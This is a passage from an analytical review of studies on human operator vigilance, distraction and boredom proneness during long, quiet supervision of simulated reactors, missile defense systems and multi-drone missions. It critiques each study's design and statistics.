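The most obvious explanation is that people with phones and books took longer to notice the alarm. This could explain some of the delay, but probably not why some people failed altogether, at least in the two earlier groups. The alarm and the supervisor's questions both appeared on the main display, so anyone who looked up to answer the next question would have seen the alarm within about 20 minutes.

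Distractions may have done more harm after the alarm. The ban covered the whole session, so operators who were allowed distractions could presumably have turned back to their phones when stuck on a difficult step. Many probably did get stuck, since successful operators took 51 minutes on average to complete a 20-minute procedure. Thornburg and colleagues blame the procedures' confusing language and format, along with the short training, which consisted of 10 to 15 minutes of slides. They don't report where operators' attention went after the alarm started.

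A third possibility is that people with nothing else to do prepared better. Each workstation had a binder of emergency procedures, and volunteers could practice on a spare reactor loop shown on the second screen. Reading the binder and trying out the controls were among the few pastimes the ban permitted. If bored people did this, they would have had an advantage over people who spent the same hours online.

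These explanations have different implications for a professional control room. If the ban helped novices mainly by making them practice, it would do little for trained crews, who already know their procedures. If it kept people from giving up halfway through an emergency, it might also matter less to crews, who have much stronger reasons to persist. If it helped people notice the alarm sooner, a louder alarm might do the same. Recording how long each person took to open the binder, and what they did afterward, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

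### The late alarms and the four-hour limit

The success rate fell from 92 percent (11 of 12) with the earliest alarm to 58 percent (7 of 12) with the middle one and 33 percent (4 of 12) with the latest. At first sight, this is strong evidence that long monitoring makes people worse at handling an emergency.

However, the session always ended after four hours. People with the latest alarm had only 30 minutes to do a job that took successful operators 51 minutes on average. Thornburg and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biased the result for the latest group. They still conclude that an additional hour of monitoring lowered the success rate, because the middle group also did worse than the earliest one. But the middle group also had less time, 90 minutes instead of 150. Someone who needed 100 minutes would have succeeded with the earliest alarm and failed with the middle one, however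 alert they were.

The time limit alone could have produced all of these figures. Suppose onset time had no effect, and that in every group of twelve, four people needed 25 minutes, three needed an hour, four needed two hours and one needed more than two and a half hours. Then 11 people would succeed in the earliest group, 7 in the middle group and 4 in the latest, as in the experiment. Those who succeeded would take 52 minutes on average, compared with 51 in the experiment.

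In this example, successful operators in the earliest group would take the longest on average, because only they had enough time to finish slowly. The same seems to have happened in the experiment. Clearance times differed significantly between the earliest group and each later group, and the published averages imply that the earliest group was the slowest. If long monitoring had made people slower, we would expect the earliest group to be the fastest.

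Monitoring for longer may still have done some harm that the time limit hid. A fair test would give everyone the same amount of time after the alarm, even if some sessions then lasted longer. Failing that, the researchers could have compared how many people in each group finished within 30 minutes.

Thornburg and colleagues also suggest that distractions harm performance more the longer people have been on task. The ban made a difference of one person in the earliest group, three in the middle group and two in the latest. The gap did not grow steadily, and with six people in each cell it could easily have varied by chance. The time limit could also produce this pattern. If distractions only slow people down, nearly everyone will still finish when they have two and a half hours, but many more will fail when they have less.

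This experiment therefore provides little support for the paper's recommendation of shorter shifts or frequent breaks. Thornburg and colleagues make the recommendation tentatively and call for further research on both measures. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, which carry their own risks.

### Attention before the alarm

On average, volunteers directed their attention to the reactor display for 49 percent of the time, divided it for 7 percent and were distracted for 44 percent. The distracted share is the same as in Hart's experiment, although Thornburg and colleagues counted people as distracted only if they could not see the main display. Their rule is close to the narrower one that Mkrtchyan and colleagues used for nine students, who were distracted for only 12 percent of the time.

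The reactor task gave people fewer reasons to keep looking at the screen than the drone mission did. Drone operators could always try to improve their score by adding a search, whereas a reactor that is running properly needs no intervention. The nine students may also have been unusually attentive, as Mkrtchyan and colleagues believed.

The ban did not significantly change how much time people spent distracted. People without devices often looked around the laboratory instead. The only significant effect of access to distractions was more time in divided attention, such as using a phone while keeping the reactor display in view. Thornburg and colleagues don't give separate averages for the two conditions, so the ban may have reduced distraction modestly. But if the ban had a large effect on success, it probably did not work mainly by making people watch more.

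The share of time people spent in a given attention state before the alarm did not reliably predict how well they handled it (p = 0.187), but this is weak evidence that attention made no difference. Judging from the published statistics, the analysis seems to have covered only how quickly the 22 or so people who cleared the alarm did so. If so, it left out the 14 people who failed, whose attention would have been the most informative. The result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, and with so few people the true correlation could be zero or above 0.6.

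There are also good reasons to expect only a weak relationship. An operator who had watched the display closely for two hours would have seen a reactor working normally, and that would not have helped much in following a confusing procedure. The emergency also lasted so long that noticing it a minute late would hardly affect the result.

### Incoming missiles and 100 seconds to respond

In the other experiment, reported in *The impact of rapid transitions in mental workload in a supervisory control setting* (Boyer, 2014), 30 people monitored a simulated missile defense system for three hours. When missiles appeared, operators had 100 seconds to decide how to allocate equipment against them, so a one-minute delay would have used up more than half of that time.

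The first missiles came after 40, 100 or 160 minutes, and the emergency was either easy or hard, with five people in each of the six combinations. Boyer describes two emergencies per session. A later account, written to test a computer model of attention, describes only one, in which people had to track either three or six threats.

Everyone in the missile experiment had the same 100 seconds, so it avoids the problem with the reactor experiment's time limit and is a better test of whether people respond worse after monitoring for longer. It does not show a steady decline. Harder emergencies led to clearly worse scores, but the later account reports that when the emergency began had no significant effect on how many threats people tracked. Boyer found that the people who faced the hard emergency after 100 minutes did worse than the other groups.

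These two findings are compatible, because an analysis can find no overall effect of onset time even though one of six groups has an especially low average. But that low average may be due to chance. One of the three hard groups had to come last, and with five people in each, one or two poor performers could have determined which.

The absence of an overall effect is also weak evidence. With ten people at each onset time, a comparison of two onset times would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline over three hours. Still, if longer monitoring were as harmful as the fall from 92 to 33 percent in the reactor experiment suggests, the people who waited 160 minutes should have done worst, and they did not.

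### Why the middle of the session might be worst

Boyer also measured brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). A sensor on the forehead shines near-infrared light into the head and measures how much returns. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the device can estimate the levels of oxygenated and deoxygenated hemoglobin in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and deliberate thought. This region normally receives more oxygen-rich blood when it becomes more active.

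People whose first emergency came 100 minutes into the task responded more weakly than those whose first came earlier or later. *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task* (Boyer, Cummings and colleagues, 2015) describes this as the point when people were least engaged and least "primed", or ready to act.

This explanation is plausible. After 40 minutes, people are still fairly fresh and remember their training. After 160 minutes, they may be tired, but they know that only 20 minutes remain. If they volunteered for an experiment on emergencies and have not yet seen one, they have good reason to expect one soon. In the middle of the session, they have neither advantage. Hart's volunteers showed a slightly similar pattern, since their directed attention stopped falling in the final hour.

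If expectation does explain the recovery, it would not help a drone operator much. Real shifts usually end without an emergency, so an operator has less reason to expect one as the end approaches. The low point in the middle might then last until the end. Laboratory studies with a fixed length and a guaranteed emergency could therefore underestimate how unprepared people are late in a real shift.

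The weakest brain response and the worst score in the hard condition both occurred at 100 minutes, but this may be a coincidence. Even if the two were unrelated, they would have a one in three chance of falling at the same onset time.

### What the brain measurements missed

The fNIRS readings did not differ significantly between easy and hard emergencies, although people scored much worse on the hard ones. This is surprising for a method intended to measure mental workload. *Cognitive Workload and Workload Transitions Elicit Curvilinear Hemodynamics During Spatial Working Memory* cites a 2013 study of a similar task by Durantin and colleagues, in which oxygenation in part of the prefrontal cortex rose with the number of aircraft a person had to supervise.

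One possible reason is that even the easy emergency demanded nearly all the effort people could give. More missiles would then lower their scores without making their brains work harder. The hard emergency may have overwhelmed some people, so that they stopped trying to deal with all of it, which would reduce the response. With only 15 people at each level of difficulty, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

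The weaker response at 100 minutes is hard to interpret. It may reflect lower effort or alertness, but researchers would usually support that interpretation by showing that the signal rises when people have to work harder, and in this experiment it did not.

Boyer and colleagues, two of whom worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, did the research with funding from the US Missile Defense Agency. They suggest that a system could use fNIRS to recognize when an operator's attention is poor and adapt automatically. The warning would have to come during the quiet period, because a weak response to the missiles would appear only after the emergency had begun, when it was too late to do much about it.

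Boyer found some evidence for an earlier signal. Blood oxygenation changed during the watch in a way that matched the familiar decline in vigilance over the first 30 minutes, and levels of deoxygenated hemoglobin were among the best predictors of performance. However, a useful warning system would have to recognize inattention in a particular person at a particular moment, which is much harder than finding an average difference between groups.

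### When attention just before an emergency matters

In the missile experiment, unlike the reactor experiment, attention before the emergency was one of the most important predictors of performance. Boyer also lists video game use, deoxygenated hemoglobin and agreeableness, a personality trait. The list is somewhat uncertain because 30 people is a small sample for choosing among many possible predictors.

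The difference between the two experiments makes sense given how long their emergencies lasted. Someone who needs 30 seconds to turn back to the screen and understand the situation loses almost a third of a 100-second emergency, but only about 1 percent of the 51 minutes that successful reactor operators took on average.

In Hart's slow mission, an operator could be away for several minutes with little harm, but an absence that long could miss the whole of an event that lasts 100 seconds. Two operators might each be distracted for 40 percent of a four-hour watch, with no alarm loud enough to call them back.

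| Pattern of distraction | Chance of being away when the emergency begins | Usual result of being away |
|---|---|---|
| 96 absences of 1 minute | 40% | Loses 30 seconds on average and never more than 60 |
| 3 absences of 32 minutes | 40% | Misses the whole emergency |

Returning often still helps a great deal, because the first operator always has at least 40 seconds left to act. But this operator is now clearly worse off than one who was watching from the start, whereas in Hart's mission the two might have had almost the same score.

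The runner-up in that experiment returned to his screen 42 times an hour during the political debate. In a short emergency, he would probably have returned in time to respond, but not always soon enough to respond well. His score is weak evidence of how he would have handled one.

### Workload changes in a busier drone simulation

The concern behind both MIT experiments is that a sudden jump in workload will catch people unprepared. But in the drone simulation of Devlin and colleagues, a rise in workload improved performance, and whether the rise was gradual or sudden made little difference.

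The 21 students in that study each completed 15-minute scenarios in which they watched up to 16 video feeds for targets. They also rerouted drones around no-fly zones, fixed fuel leaks and answered messages. One of these secondary tasks came up every 20 seconds on average, even when the workload was low, whereas volunteers in the reactor experiment received a question every 20 minutes.

Devlin and colleagues considered two explanations for how people respond to such changes in workload. The first is that a change uses up mental resources, so performance should suffer until those resources recover. The second is that a change prompts people to reconsider how much effort the task needs, and they do well if they judge this correctly. The results fit the second explanation better. Some earlier studies found that changes in workload hurt performance, others that they helped, and others that they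 made no difference.

Operators may be able to adjust in a similar way after a quiet watch, but they first have to notice that something has changed. The students almost certainly noticed, because they were already working when the extra tasks arrived.

### Would a ban help drone operators?

The reactor experiment gives the best direct evidence that access to distractions can harm performance, and Hart's high scorers don't contradict it. Everyone in Hart's experiment could use the internet, so the high scorers might have done better or worse under a ban. Some operators in the reactor experiment also succeeded despite having access to distractions, with 8 of those 18 clearing their alarm.

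It is less clear that a ban would help in a short emergency like the missile attack. Attention just before such an emergency seems to matter most, but banning devices did not significantly reduce the time reactor operators spent looking away. An operator staring at the wall when missiles appear is no better prepared than one reading a magazine, except that the first may find it easier to return to the task. The missile experiment varied only the difficulty and timing of the emergency, so it did not test a ban directly.

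How closely drone operators need to watch would also depend on what the emergency requires. A lost data link or an aircraft heading for restricted airspace may need a response within seconds, and then operators must be watching or have a reliable alarm. A fault that takes an hour to diagnose leaves them time to turn back to the screen, so knowing the procedures matters more than watching. If the ban worked by encouraging people to practice, giving drone operators something useful to rehearse during quiet hours could bring the same benefit, and would be easier to enforce than attention to an unchanging screen.

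## Vigilance and reliance on automation in another multi-drone simulation

The MIT experiments recorded where operators' attention went, but a quiet mission produces too few events to show whether people also get worse at the work. Researchers at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, with other colleagues, instead gave 131 students about two small tasks a minute for two hours. In the second hour, the students made more mistakes on the harder of two image tasks and followed the computer's advice on it less often. *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues, 2016) first reported the experiment, and a fuller account of the same data followed.

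### Two hours with four drones

The participants were psychology students, with an average age of 20, who took part for class credit. After about an hour of training, each supervised four simulated drones. Software planned the routes, and the students' main job was to check the images the drones collected as they passed their targets. Each student received 60 images of each of two kinds.

In the easier task, the student counted green diamonds among other shapes and chose the total from eight options. In the harder task, the image contained friendly and enemy tanks that differed slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. The software marked the tanks it classified as enemies, and the student decided whether to authorize a strike. Images expired after 30 seconds in the diamond task and 20 seconds in the tank task if the student had not dealt with them.

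The software recommended an answer for every image, which the student had to confirm or change. The recommendations were right 86.7 percent of the time for 67 students and 60 percent of the time for the other 64. The researchers chose these rates because a review of 20 studies had found that automation less than about 70 percent reliable was worse than none. The tank task had only two possible answers, so 60 percent was only slightly better than random guessing.

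Between their main tasks, the students did smaller jobs such as clicking on unidentified aircraft, responding to warning lights and answering chat messages. They still rated their workload at only about 36 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### How accuracy changed

The researchers divided the session into 15-minute intervals and compared each later one with the first. The table gives the change in accuracy as an effect size, in standard deviations. A negative number means accuracy was lower than in the first interval, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

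| Minutes | Diamonds, reliable advice | Diamonds, unreliable advice | Tanks, reliable advice | Tanks, unreliable advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | -0.49* | -0.95* | -0.79* | -0.29 |
| 30–45 | 0.37* | -0.28 | -0.01 | 0.05 |
| 45–60 | -0.81* | -1.05* | -0.09 | -0.62* |
| 60–75 | -0.07 | -0.40* | -0.47* | -0.53* |
| 75–90 | 0.20 | -0.10 | -1.02* | -1.04* |
| 90–105 | 0.18 | -0.39* | -0.37 | -1.99* |
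| 105–120 | 0.28* | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The researchers conclude that vigilance declined on the tank task, especially when the advice was unreliable. Averaged over the second hour, accuracy on tanks was about 0.8 standard deviations below its starting level with unreliable advice and about 0.4 below with reliable advice. Accuracy on diamonds showed no lasting decline.

Students given unreliable advice performed steadily on tanks for 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour and then recovered completely. This timing is unusual because a vigilance decrement normally appears early in a watch.

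The researchers were testing the resource account, in which watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover. They suggest that the light workload used up these resources slowly, that motivation also fell, and that a final effort made up for both. A final effort is plausible, because the students could see their drones nearing the end of their routes. But an explanation that combines slow depletion, falling motivation and a late recovery could fit almost any pattern of results.

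Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that some intervals contained harder images. Accuracy on diamonds fell and recovered twice within 75 minutes, which is not how people tire. The two groups consisted of different people, but their accuracy on this task rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92 across the seven intervals, so something in the mission itself probably caused the changes.

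The researchers acknowledge that differences between intervals in the number of images and the reliability of the advice, though modest, may have added noise. But if everyone saw the same images in the same order, these differences would not average out over 131 people. Each interval contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so two or three difficult ones could lower the whole group's accuracy in that interval. Showing each student the images in a different order would have separated the effect of time from that of the images.

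This weakens the evidence for a decline on the tank task too. Both groups did about one standard deviation worse between 75 and 90 minutes, possibly because of fatigue or a hard set of images. The very large drop in the next interval occurred only in the group with unreliable advice, so hard images alone can't explain it. But the two groups received different recommendations, and some wrong recommendations may have been more misleading than others.

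### Why people stopped following the advice

Wohleber and colleagues expected tired students to rely more on the automation, since confirming a recommendation is the easiest thing to do. On the tank task, reliance instead fell over time at both levels of reliability, though it fell less when the advice was more reliable. The trend for diamonds was hard to interpret.

The study measured reliance as the percentage of recommendations that a student confirmed. This measure mixes deference with independent agreement, because a student who judges every image correctly without looking at the advice will still agree with it whenever it is right. A fall in agreement can therefore mean that students have become better at spotting bad advice, or that they have started to reject good advice.

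Accuracy helps to tell these apart. The following invented example has 100 tank images, with 60 correct recommendations and 40 wrong ones.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 54 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 74% | 74% |
| Later, if the student spots more errors | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 58% | 90% |
| Later, if the student also rejects good advice | 42 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 58% | 66% |

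For much of the second hour of the tank task, the students' agreement with the recommendations and their accuracy were both below their starting levels. They were probably rejecting more of the correct recommendations, since rejecting more of the wrong ones alone would have raised their accuracy. This assumes that the reliability of the advice stayed the same.

The researchers suggest that tired people ignored the recommendations because weighing them felt like an extra task. Careless clicking would have a similar effect, since a student who chose at random would agree with the software only half the time. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that a bored operator will approve whatever the computer proposes.

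Too much work may have the same effect as too little. *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* by Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) describes a far more demanding version of the simulation, in which overloaded people also used the automation less and neglected more images.

### Engagement, distress and personality

The students filled in a questionnaire about how they felt, once before training and again at the end, when they described the last ten minutes. Task engagement, which combines energy, motivation and alertness, fell by 1.31 standard deviations, the clearest change in the study. Worry rose by 0.48 standard deviations among students who received unreliable advice but hardly changed among the others (0.07). Distress did not change significantly.

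The hour of training may have caused some of the drop in engagement, because the students completed the first questionnaire before it. The second questionnaire covered the last ten minutes, when accuracy on both tasks was back to its starting level or slightly above. As a group, the students therefore felt far less engaged than at the start but judged images just as accurately.

The researchers measured five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism) and found no more significant correlations between these traits and accuracy, reliance or neglected images than chance would produce. With 131 people, they would probably have detected a correlation of about 0.25, so any effect of these traits was likely small.

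Personality traits did predict how students felt afterward. More neurotic students reported more distress (a correlation of 0.29) and worry (0.33), and more conscientious ones reported less of both (-0.35 and -0.22). More extraverted students were slightly less engaged (-0.19).

The same group was more optimistic about personality in an earlier paper, *Automation Reliability And Other Contextual Factors In Multi-Uav Operator Selection* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2016). They reported that the traits associated with good performance varied with gender and the reliability of the automation. Associations that differ between subgroups are easy to find by chance, so these would need to hold up in new samples before an air force could use them to select operators.

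Students' performance was more closely related to how they felt than to their personality. After the researchers accounted for gender, gaming experience and the reliability of the advice, three states (worry, engagement and distress) explained a further 10 to 12 percent of the variation in how accurately students counted diamonds and how many images of each kind they neglected. Less worried students counted diamonds more accurately, and more engaged students let fewer diamond images expire. On tanks, more distressed students were less accurate when the advice was unreliable but more accurate when it was reliable.

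According to the paper's text, distressed students let more images expire, but the printed coefficients for distress and neglect (-0.25 for tanks and -0.21 for diamonds) imply that they let fewer expire. The text is probably right, since it fits the researchers' overall conclusion that distress went with poorer performance.

These analyses used average performance over the second hour, so they don't show whose performance declined most. Students reported their feelings after the mission, so struggling with the tanks may have caused some of their distress. Measuring distress halfway through and comparing it with later accuracy would have been a better test of whether distress reduces accuracy.

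### How the design differs from the MIT missions

Both this simulation and Hart's gave one person four vehicles and a light workload, but they demanded very different things from the operator.

| | Hart's experiment | The two-hour experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People with usable data | 30 | 131 |
| Length | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Demands from the system | 2 to 6 schedule reviews an hour, plus occasional messages and targets | About 2 tasks a minute |
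| Time allowed for the main requests | Prompt kept blinking until answered | 20 or 30 seconds |
| Other activities | Internet, phones, books and conversation | Not reported |
| Evidence about attention | Video of each person | Answers, expired images and questionnaires |

The students had little freedom to do anything else, whatever the rules on phones, because an image arrived about once a minute. Someone who turned away for ten minutes would let about ten images expire, whereas an operator in the MIT mission could read for that long without missing anything.

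The steady flow of tasks, with up to 120 images for each student to judge, gave the researchers much better data on performance. But it also removed the long idle periods that made the MIT missions resemble real ones, and the researchers did not record where the students were looking.

### Why falling accuracy and falling attention are different findings

The decline in directed attention in Hart's experiment was a change in behavior, and many participants could look away without harming their results. Accuracy on the tank images measured how well students judged what they saw. A student who opened an image and misjudged it would probably have counted as fully attentive on Hart's video.

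The closest measure of distraction in the two-hour experiment is neglect, the share of images that expired before students opened them. Neglect increased after 45 minutes on both tasks, regardless of how reliable the advice was. Without video, though, there is no way to know whether a student missed an image while looking out of the window or while busy with a chat message.

Attention can also decline without visibly affecting performance. In *Operator Engagement During Prolonged Simulated UAV Operation* by Roy, Bovo and colleagues, five volunteers monitored a screen for two hours without a break, with phones off and watches removed. The screen showed ten drones, but each volunteer was responsible for one, and only ten alarms occurred, which made the task about as quiet as the MIT missions.

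An eye tracker recorded significantly fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) in the last 20 minutes than in the first 40. All five volunteers said their minds had wandered, and one sang to stay alert. Their response times did not change significantly, but five people are too few to rule out a substantial slowdown. Roy and colleagues also found that responses tended to be slower when fixations were fewer.

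The volunteers looked outside the screen more often than at any single area on it, even though they had no phones or books. They looked away less as time went on. A researcher who counted only these glances might have concluded that the volunteers became more attentive, although they reported feeling less engaged.

*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* by Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) describes a more direct attempt to separate the two kinds of decline. Twelve volunteers monitored one simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged each significant change it made. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and people responded more slowly after longer waits. They explored the display less after long waits and late in the session, but blinks, eyelid opening and other eye measures distinguished the effect of waiting from that of time spent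 on the task.

This supports treating disengagement and falling vigilance as separate problems. More frequent tasks might help an operator who has disengaged, while one who has been working for too long may need a rest. However, the longest wait was a minute and a half, so the results may not apply to an operator who has had nothing to do for half an hour.

### Other long simulations with several drones

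Few researchers have measured attention or missed events for an hour or more while one person supervises several drones. Kelley and colleagues list earlier vigilance studies of drone operators that lasted from 12 minutes to four hours; the four-hour one was the MIT experiment. They also cite *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* by Lin (2017), which used one-hour sessions, but with at least six events a minute.

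The most realistic long study comes from Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six of Wing's professional pilots supervise simulated deliveries in two 60-minute sessions. About 30 drones were in the air in the first session and 76 in the second. The pilots could not steer the drones, and their main decision was whether to pause deliveries because of bad weather or an approaching aircraft.

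An eye tracker showed that the pilots spent 20 percent of their recorded looking time away from the four displays. This includes time spent reading the instructions, so not all of it was distraction. The published times show no clear trend over the hour, with shares of 20, 18, 21, 20, 18 and 22 percent in successive ten-minute periods.

The pilots had little chance to let their attention wander, though, because Adams and colleagues interrupted them five times in every ten minutes with questions about their workload or the situation. The pilots also wore eye-tracking glasses, a chest strap and armbands, which must have reminded them that researchers were monitoring them.

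Even under these conditions, most pilots were slow to act on an important change. About 52 minutes into each session, an experimenter replaced the weather report with one that should have led the pilot to pause deliveries. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused them when a question came about two minutes later, and three still had not after another three and a half minutes. Pilots spent only 4 percent of their total looking time on the weather display.

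Adams and colleagues describe the pilots' awareness as very good because they answered more than 92 percent of the questions correctly. But most questions concerned periods when nothing needed to change, so the right answer was "no". In the first session, seven of the twelve answers that depended on acting on the new weather report were wrong.

Poor briefing may explain part of this, since the researchers did not tell the first two pilots when to expect the update. The pilots did better in their second session, and Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), which covers a presentation of the results, attributes the improvement to better briefings. Practice could explain it equally well. In either case, these pilots looked at their displays most of the time and still didn't act on a change in a corner they rarely checked, so looking away from the displays doesn't fully explain the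 failure.

Newer work has concentrated on busier missions. In Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025), certified pilots supervised four simulated firefighting aircraft and did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially two at once. In *FleetScape* (2026), an evaluation of a new control interface, pilots supervised up to 15 drones, but each mission lasted only seven minutes. Such short trials can show whether an interface is usable, but not whether operators will still be monitoring it in the third hour.

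## Boredom proneness and other personal traits as predictors

If some people cope with quiet shifts much better than others, an air force could try to identify them before training. In two of the long MIT experiments, volunteers filled in questionnaires about boredom proneness and personality. Neither experiment showed that boredom-prone people monitored worse, but both were too small to detect anything except a strong relationship. A survey of airline pilots suggests that the relationship is weak.

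### The Boredom Proneness Scale

Most research on the trait uses the Boredom Proneness Scale, which the psychologists Farmer and Sundberg published in 1986. It has 28 statements that people mark as true or false. One is that time always seems to go slowly, and others concern how patiently a person waits or how much variety and excitement they need. Each answer that indicates a person is easily bored earns a point, so scores run from 0 to 28.

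Mkrtchyan and colleagues put the average American score on the true-false version of the Boredom Proneness Scale at about 10.5, and describe scores below 5 as very low and above 15 as very high. Some researchers instead ask people to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, which gives totals between 28 and 196. These totals can't be compared directly with true-false scores.

Boredom proneness scores are fairly stable over a short period. Bhana's *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots* reports that when Farmer and Sundberg gave people the scale twice, a week apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.83 (0.88 for women and 0.74 for men). But boredom seems to peak in adolescence and diminish with age, so a 20-year-old recruit's score may be a poor guide to the same person's boredom proneness at 35.

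### Criticisms and shorter versions

It isn't clear how many things the scale measures. Martarelli and Jost (2023), in *Methodological approaches to boredom and its measurement*, note that researchers who grouped statements that people answer in similar ways have found between two and five groups. The two most common concern a need for outside stimulation and the ability to keep oneself interested. Two people with the same total score can therefore have different problems on a quiet watch, as one may crave excitement while the other may be unable to think of anything to do.

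Some statements on the boredom proneness scale don't mention boredom. Someone who finds it hard to entertain themselves may be prone to boredom, but may also be depressed. Scores correlate with anxiety, anger and depression, so a link between scores and poor performance might not be due to boredom. Martarelli and Jost also report doubts about whether boredom proneness is a distinct, lasting trait and whether existing questionnaires capture it.

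Researchers have tried to fix some of these problems by shortening the scale. A 12-item version from 2005 gives separate scores for the two most common groups of statements. In 2017, Struk and colleagues introduced an eight-item version that gives a single score. They dropped statements that distinguished poorly between people and reworded those where disagreeing had indicated boredom. People sometimes answer these reversed statements differently just because of the wording, which can make one trait look like two.

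People answer the eight statements very consistently, with an internal consistency of 0.93 (out of a maximum of 1) in one later sample, compared with 0.75 to 0.91 for the original scale. But this doesn't show that the statements measure boredom proneness, and some of them still don't mention boredom. Other researchers responded in 2019 with a four-item scale that simply asks people how often they get bored and how prone to it they are.

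The long simulations that measured boredom proneness used the original scale or a variant of it, so they share its problems. A better questionnaire might predict performance somewhat more accurately, but no one has tested any of the shorter versions on a quiet four-hour watch.

### Why boredom-prone people might monitor worse

The main laboratory evidence comes from a 1995 study by Sawin and Scerbo, who gave people the boredom proneness scale before a vigilance test. According to Bhana, scores predicted both how bored people felt and how well they performed. Sawin and Scerbo called this evidence for a "long-sought, elusive link" between trait boredom and vigilance. In a 2001 study by Kass and colleagues, performance declined much sooner in people with high scores than in others.

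Boredom-prone people also report more lapses of attention in everyday life. In a 2003 study of military personnel and students, two parts of the boredom proneness scale, one on emotional reactions to boredom and one on the passing of time, correlated at 0.52 and 0.53 with a questionnaire on how easily people get distracted. In 2006, Cheyne and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.33 between boredom proneness and attention problems. All of these correlations are between questionnaires, so they may partly reflect people who describe themselves harshly on everything.

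The laboratory results might not carry over to a long drone mission, partly because an earlier decline matters less in a longer session. Suppose a boredom-prone person's performance drops to a lower level after 10 minutes, and another person's drops to the same level after 30. In a 40-minute test, the first person spends 30 minutes at the lower level and the second spends only 10. In a four-hour mission, they spend 230 and 210 minutes there, so their average performance is almost the same.

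The other reason is that a bored person in a classic vigilance test can do little except watch or stop watching, whereas drone operators in the MIT missions could also give themselves extra work. Some boredom-prone people are apathetic and lose interest in their surroundings, while others are agitated and keep looking for something worth doing. An apathetic operator might leave the vehicles to run on their own, while an agitated one might add dozens of searches, which was associated with finding targets sooner in Hart's experiment. If both types were in the same experiment, their results could partly cancel out.

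### What the long simulations found

The nine students in the experiment with sound alerts averaged 7.8 on the 28-item boredom proneness scale, with a standard deviation of 4.0 and scores from 4 to 16. Mkrtchyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance, and the best and worst performers had the same level of boredom proneness. The researchers conclude that boredom proneness was not a major factor in performance.

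Comparing the best and worst performers adds very little. Even if boredom proneness and performance had a true correlation of -0.3, the best of nine performers would still be at least as boredom-prone as the worst about a quarter of the time.

The correlation also depended heavily on how one student happened to perform. That student's boredom proneness score of 16 was so far above the average that it accounts for about half of the variation in the group's scores.

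Mkrtchyan and colleagues write that, given the students' low boredom proneness scores, it is not surprising that they were distracted only 12 percent of the time. Comparing each student's score with how often they were distracted would test this more directly, but the researchers report correlations only with performance. The students also may not have come from a population unusually resistant to boredom, because with nine people, an average score of 7.8 is compatible with a true average from about 5 to 11, which includes the American average.

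The 30 volunteers in the missile defense experiment completed a 24-item version of the scale and averaged 5.8, equivalent to about 6.8 out of 28, so they also scored low. A regression showed no effect of boredom proneness on attention, but the group that performed worst on the emergency had the highest average boredom proneness.

These two results don't conflict, because the regression concerned attention and the group comparison concerned performance. The groups were small, and one of them had to have the highest average boredom proneness, so it may be a coincidence that this group also performed worst. If it isn't, the group may have done badly partly because it contained more boredom-prone people, rather than because of when its emergency began.

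Kelley and colleagues were well placed to test whether boredom-prone people decline sooner, because their soldiers' accuracy clearly fell during the first 45 minutes of the slower task. All 22 soldiers completed the 28-item scale, with ratings from 1 to 7. But the researchers used the scores only to adjust their other analyses, and they don't report whether the more boredom-prone soldiers made more mistakes or got worse earlier.

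Hart's experiment would have been the most useful place to test whether boredom proneness predicts distraction, because its volunteers varied so widely in how distracted they were. Hart's thesis reports no measure of boredom proneness. The abstract of the 2013 paper by Mastracchio and colleagues mentions none either, although it says that the findings have implications for selecting personnel.

### How strong a relationship to expect

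Bhana surveyed 273 pilots at a major American airline, about 4.5 percent of its pilots. They completed the Boredom Proneness Scale and answered questions about complacency, which means trusting the automation too much and failing to check what it is doing. Bhana based the complacency questions on incidents that crews had reported to NASA.

More boredom-prone pilots reported more complacency, but the correlation was only 0.18, so boredom proneness accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in complacency. Given the sample size, the true correlation is probably between 0.06 and 0.29.

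We should expect a weak correlation if boredom proneness affects behavior mainly by making people feel bored. In the survey, boredom proneness correlated at 0.50 with how bored pilots said they were on most flights, and this reported boredom correlated at 0.31 with complacency. If the trait acted only through felt boredom, its correlation with complacency would be the product of these two correlations, or about 0.15, which is close to the 0.18 that Bhana found.

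The correlation of 0.50 is also higher than those Thompson and colleagues found in their small sample of Predator crews. The difference may be due to chance, but the surveys also asked different things. A pilot asked about most flights gives an overall impression, which is closer to a trait than a rating of one shift is.

Bhana's results don't show that boredom proneness causes complacency. Pilots who are more willing to admit faults may have scored higher on both questionnaires. Complacency could also make pilots feel bored, since a pilot who leaves everything to the automation has less to do. No one checked whether the pilots who reported more complacency actually missed more.

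Emotional reaction to boredom, one part of the scale, correlated more strongly with complacency than the total score did. Pilots with stronger reactions reported more complacency (a correlation of 0.29), while those who were good at keeping themselves interested reported slightly less (-0.14). This suggests that how pilots cope with boredom may matter more than how easily they get bored. But Bhana compared five parts of the scale with several kinds of complacency, and the strongest of many correlations is usually an overestimate.

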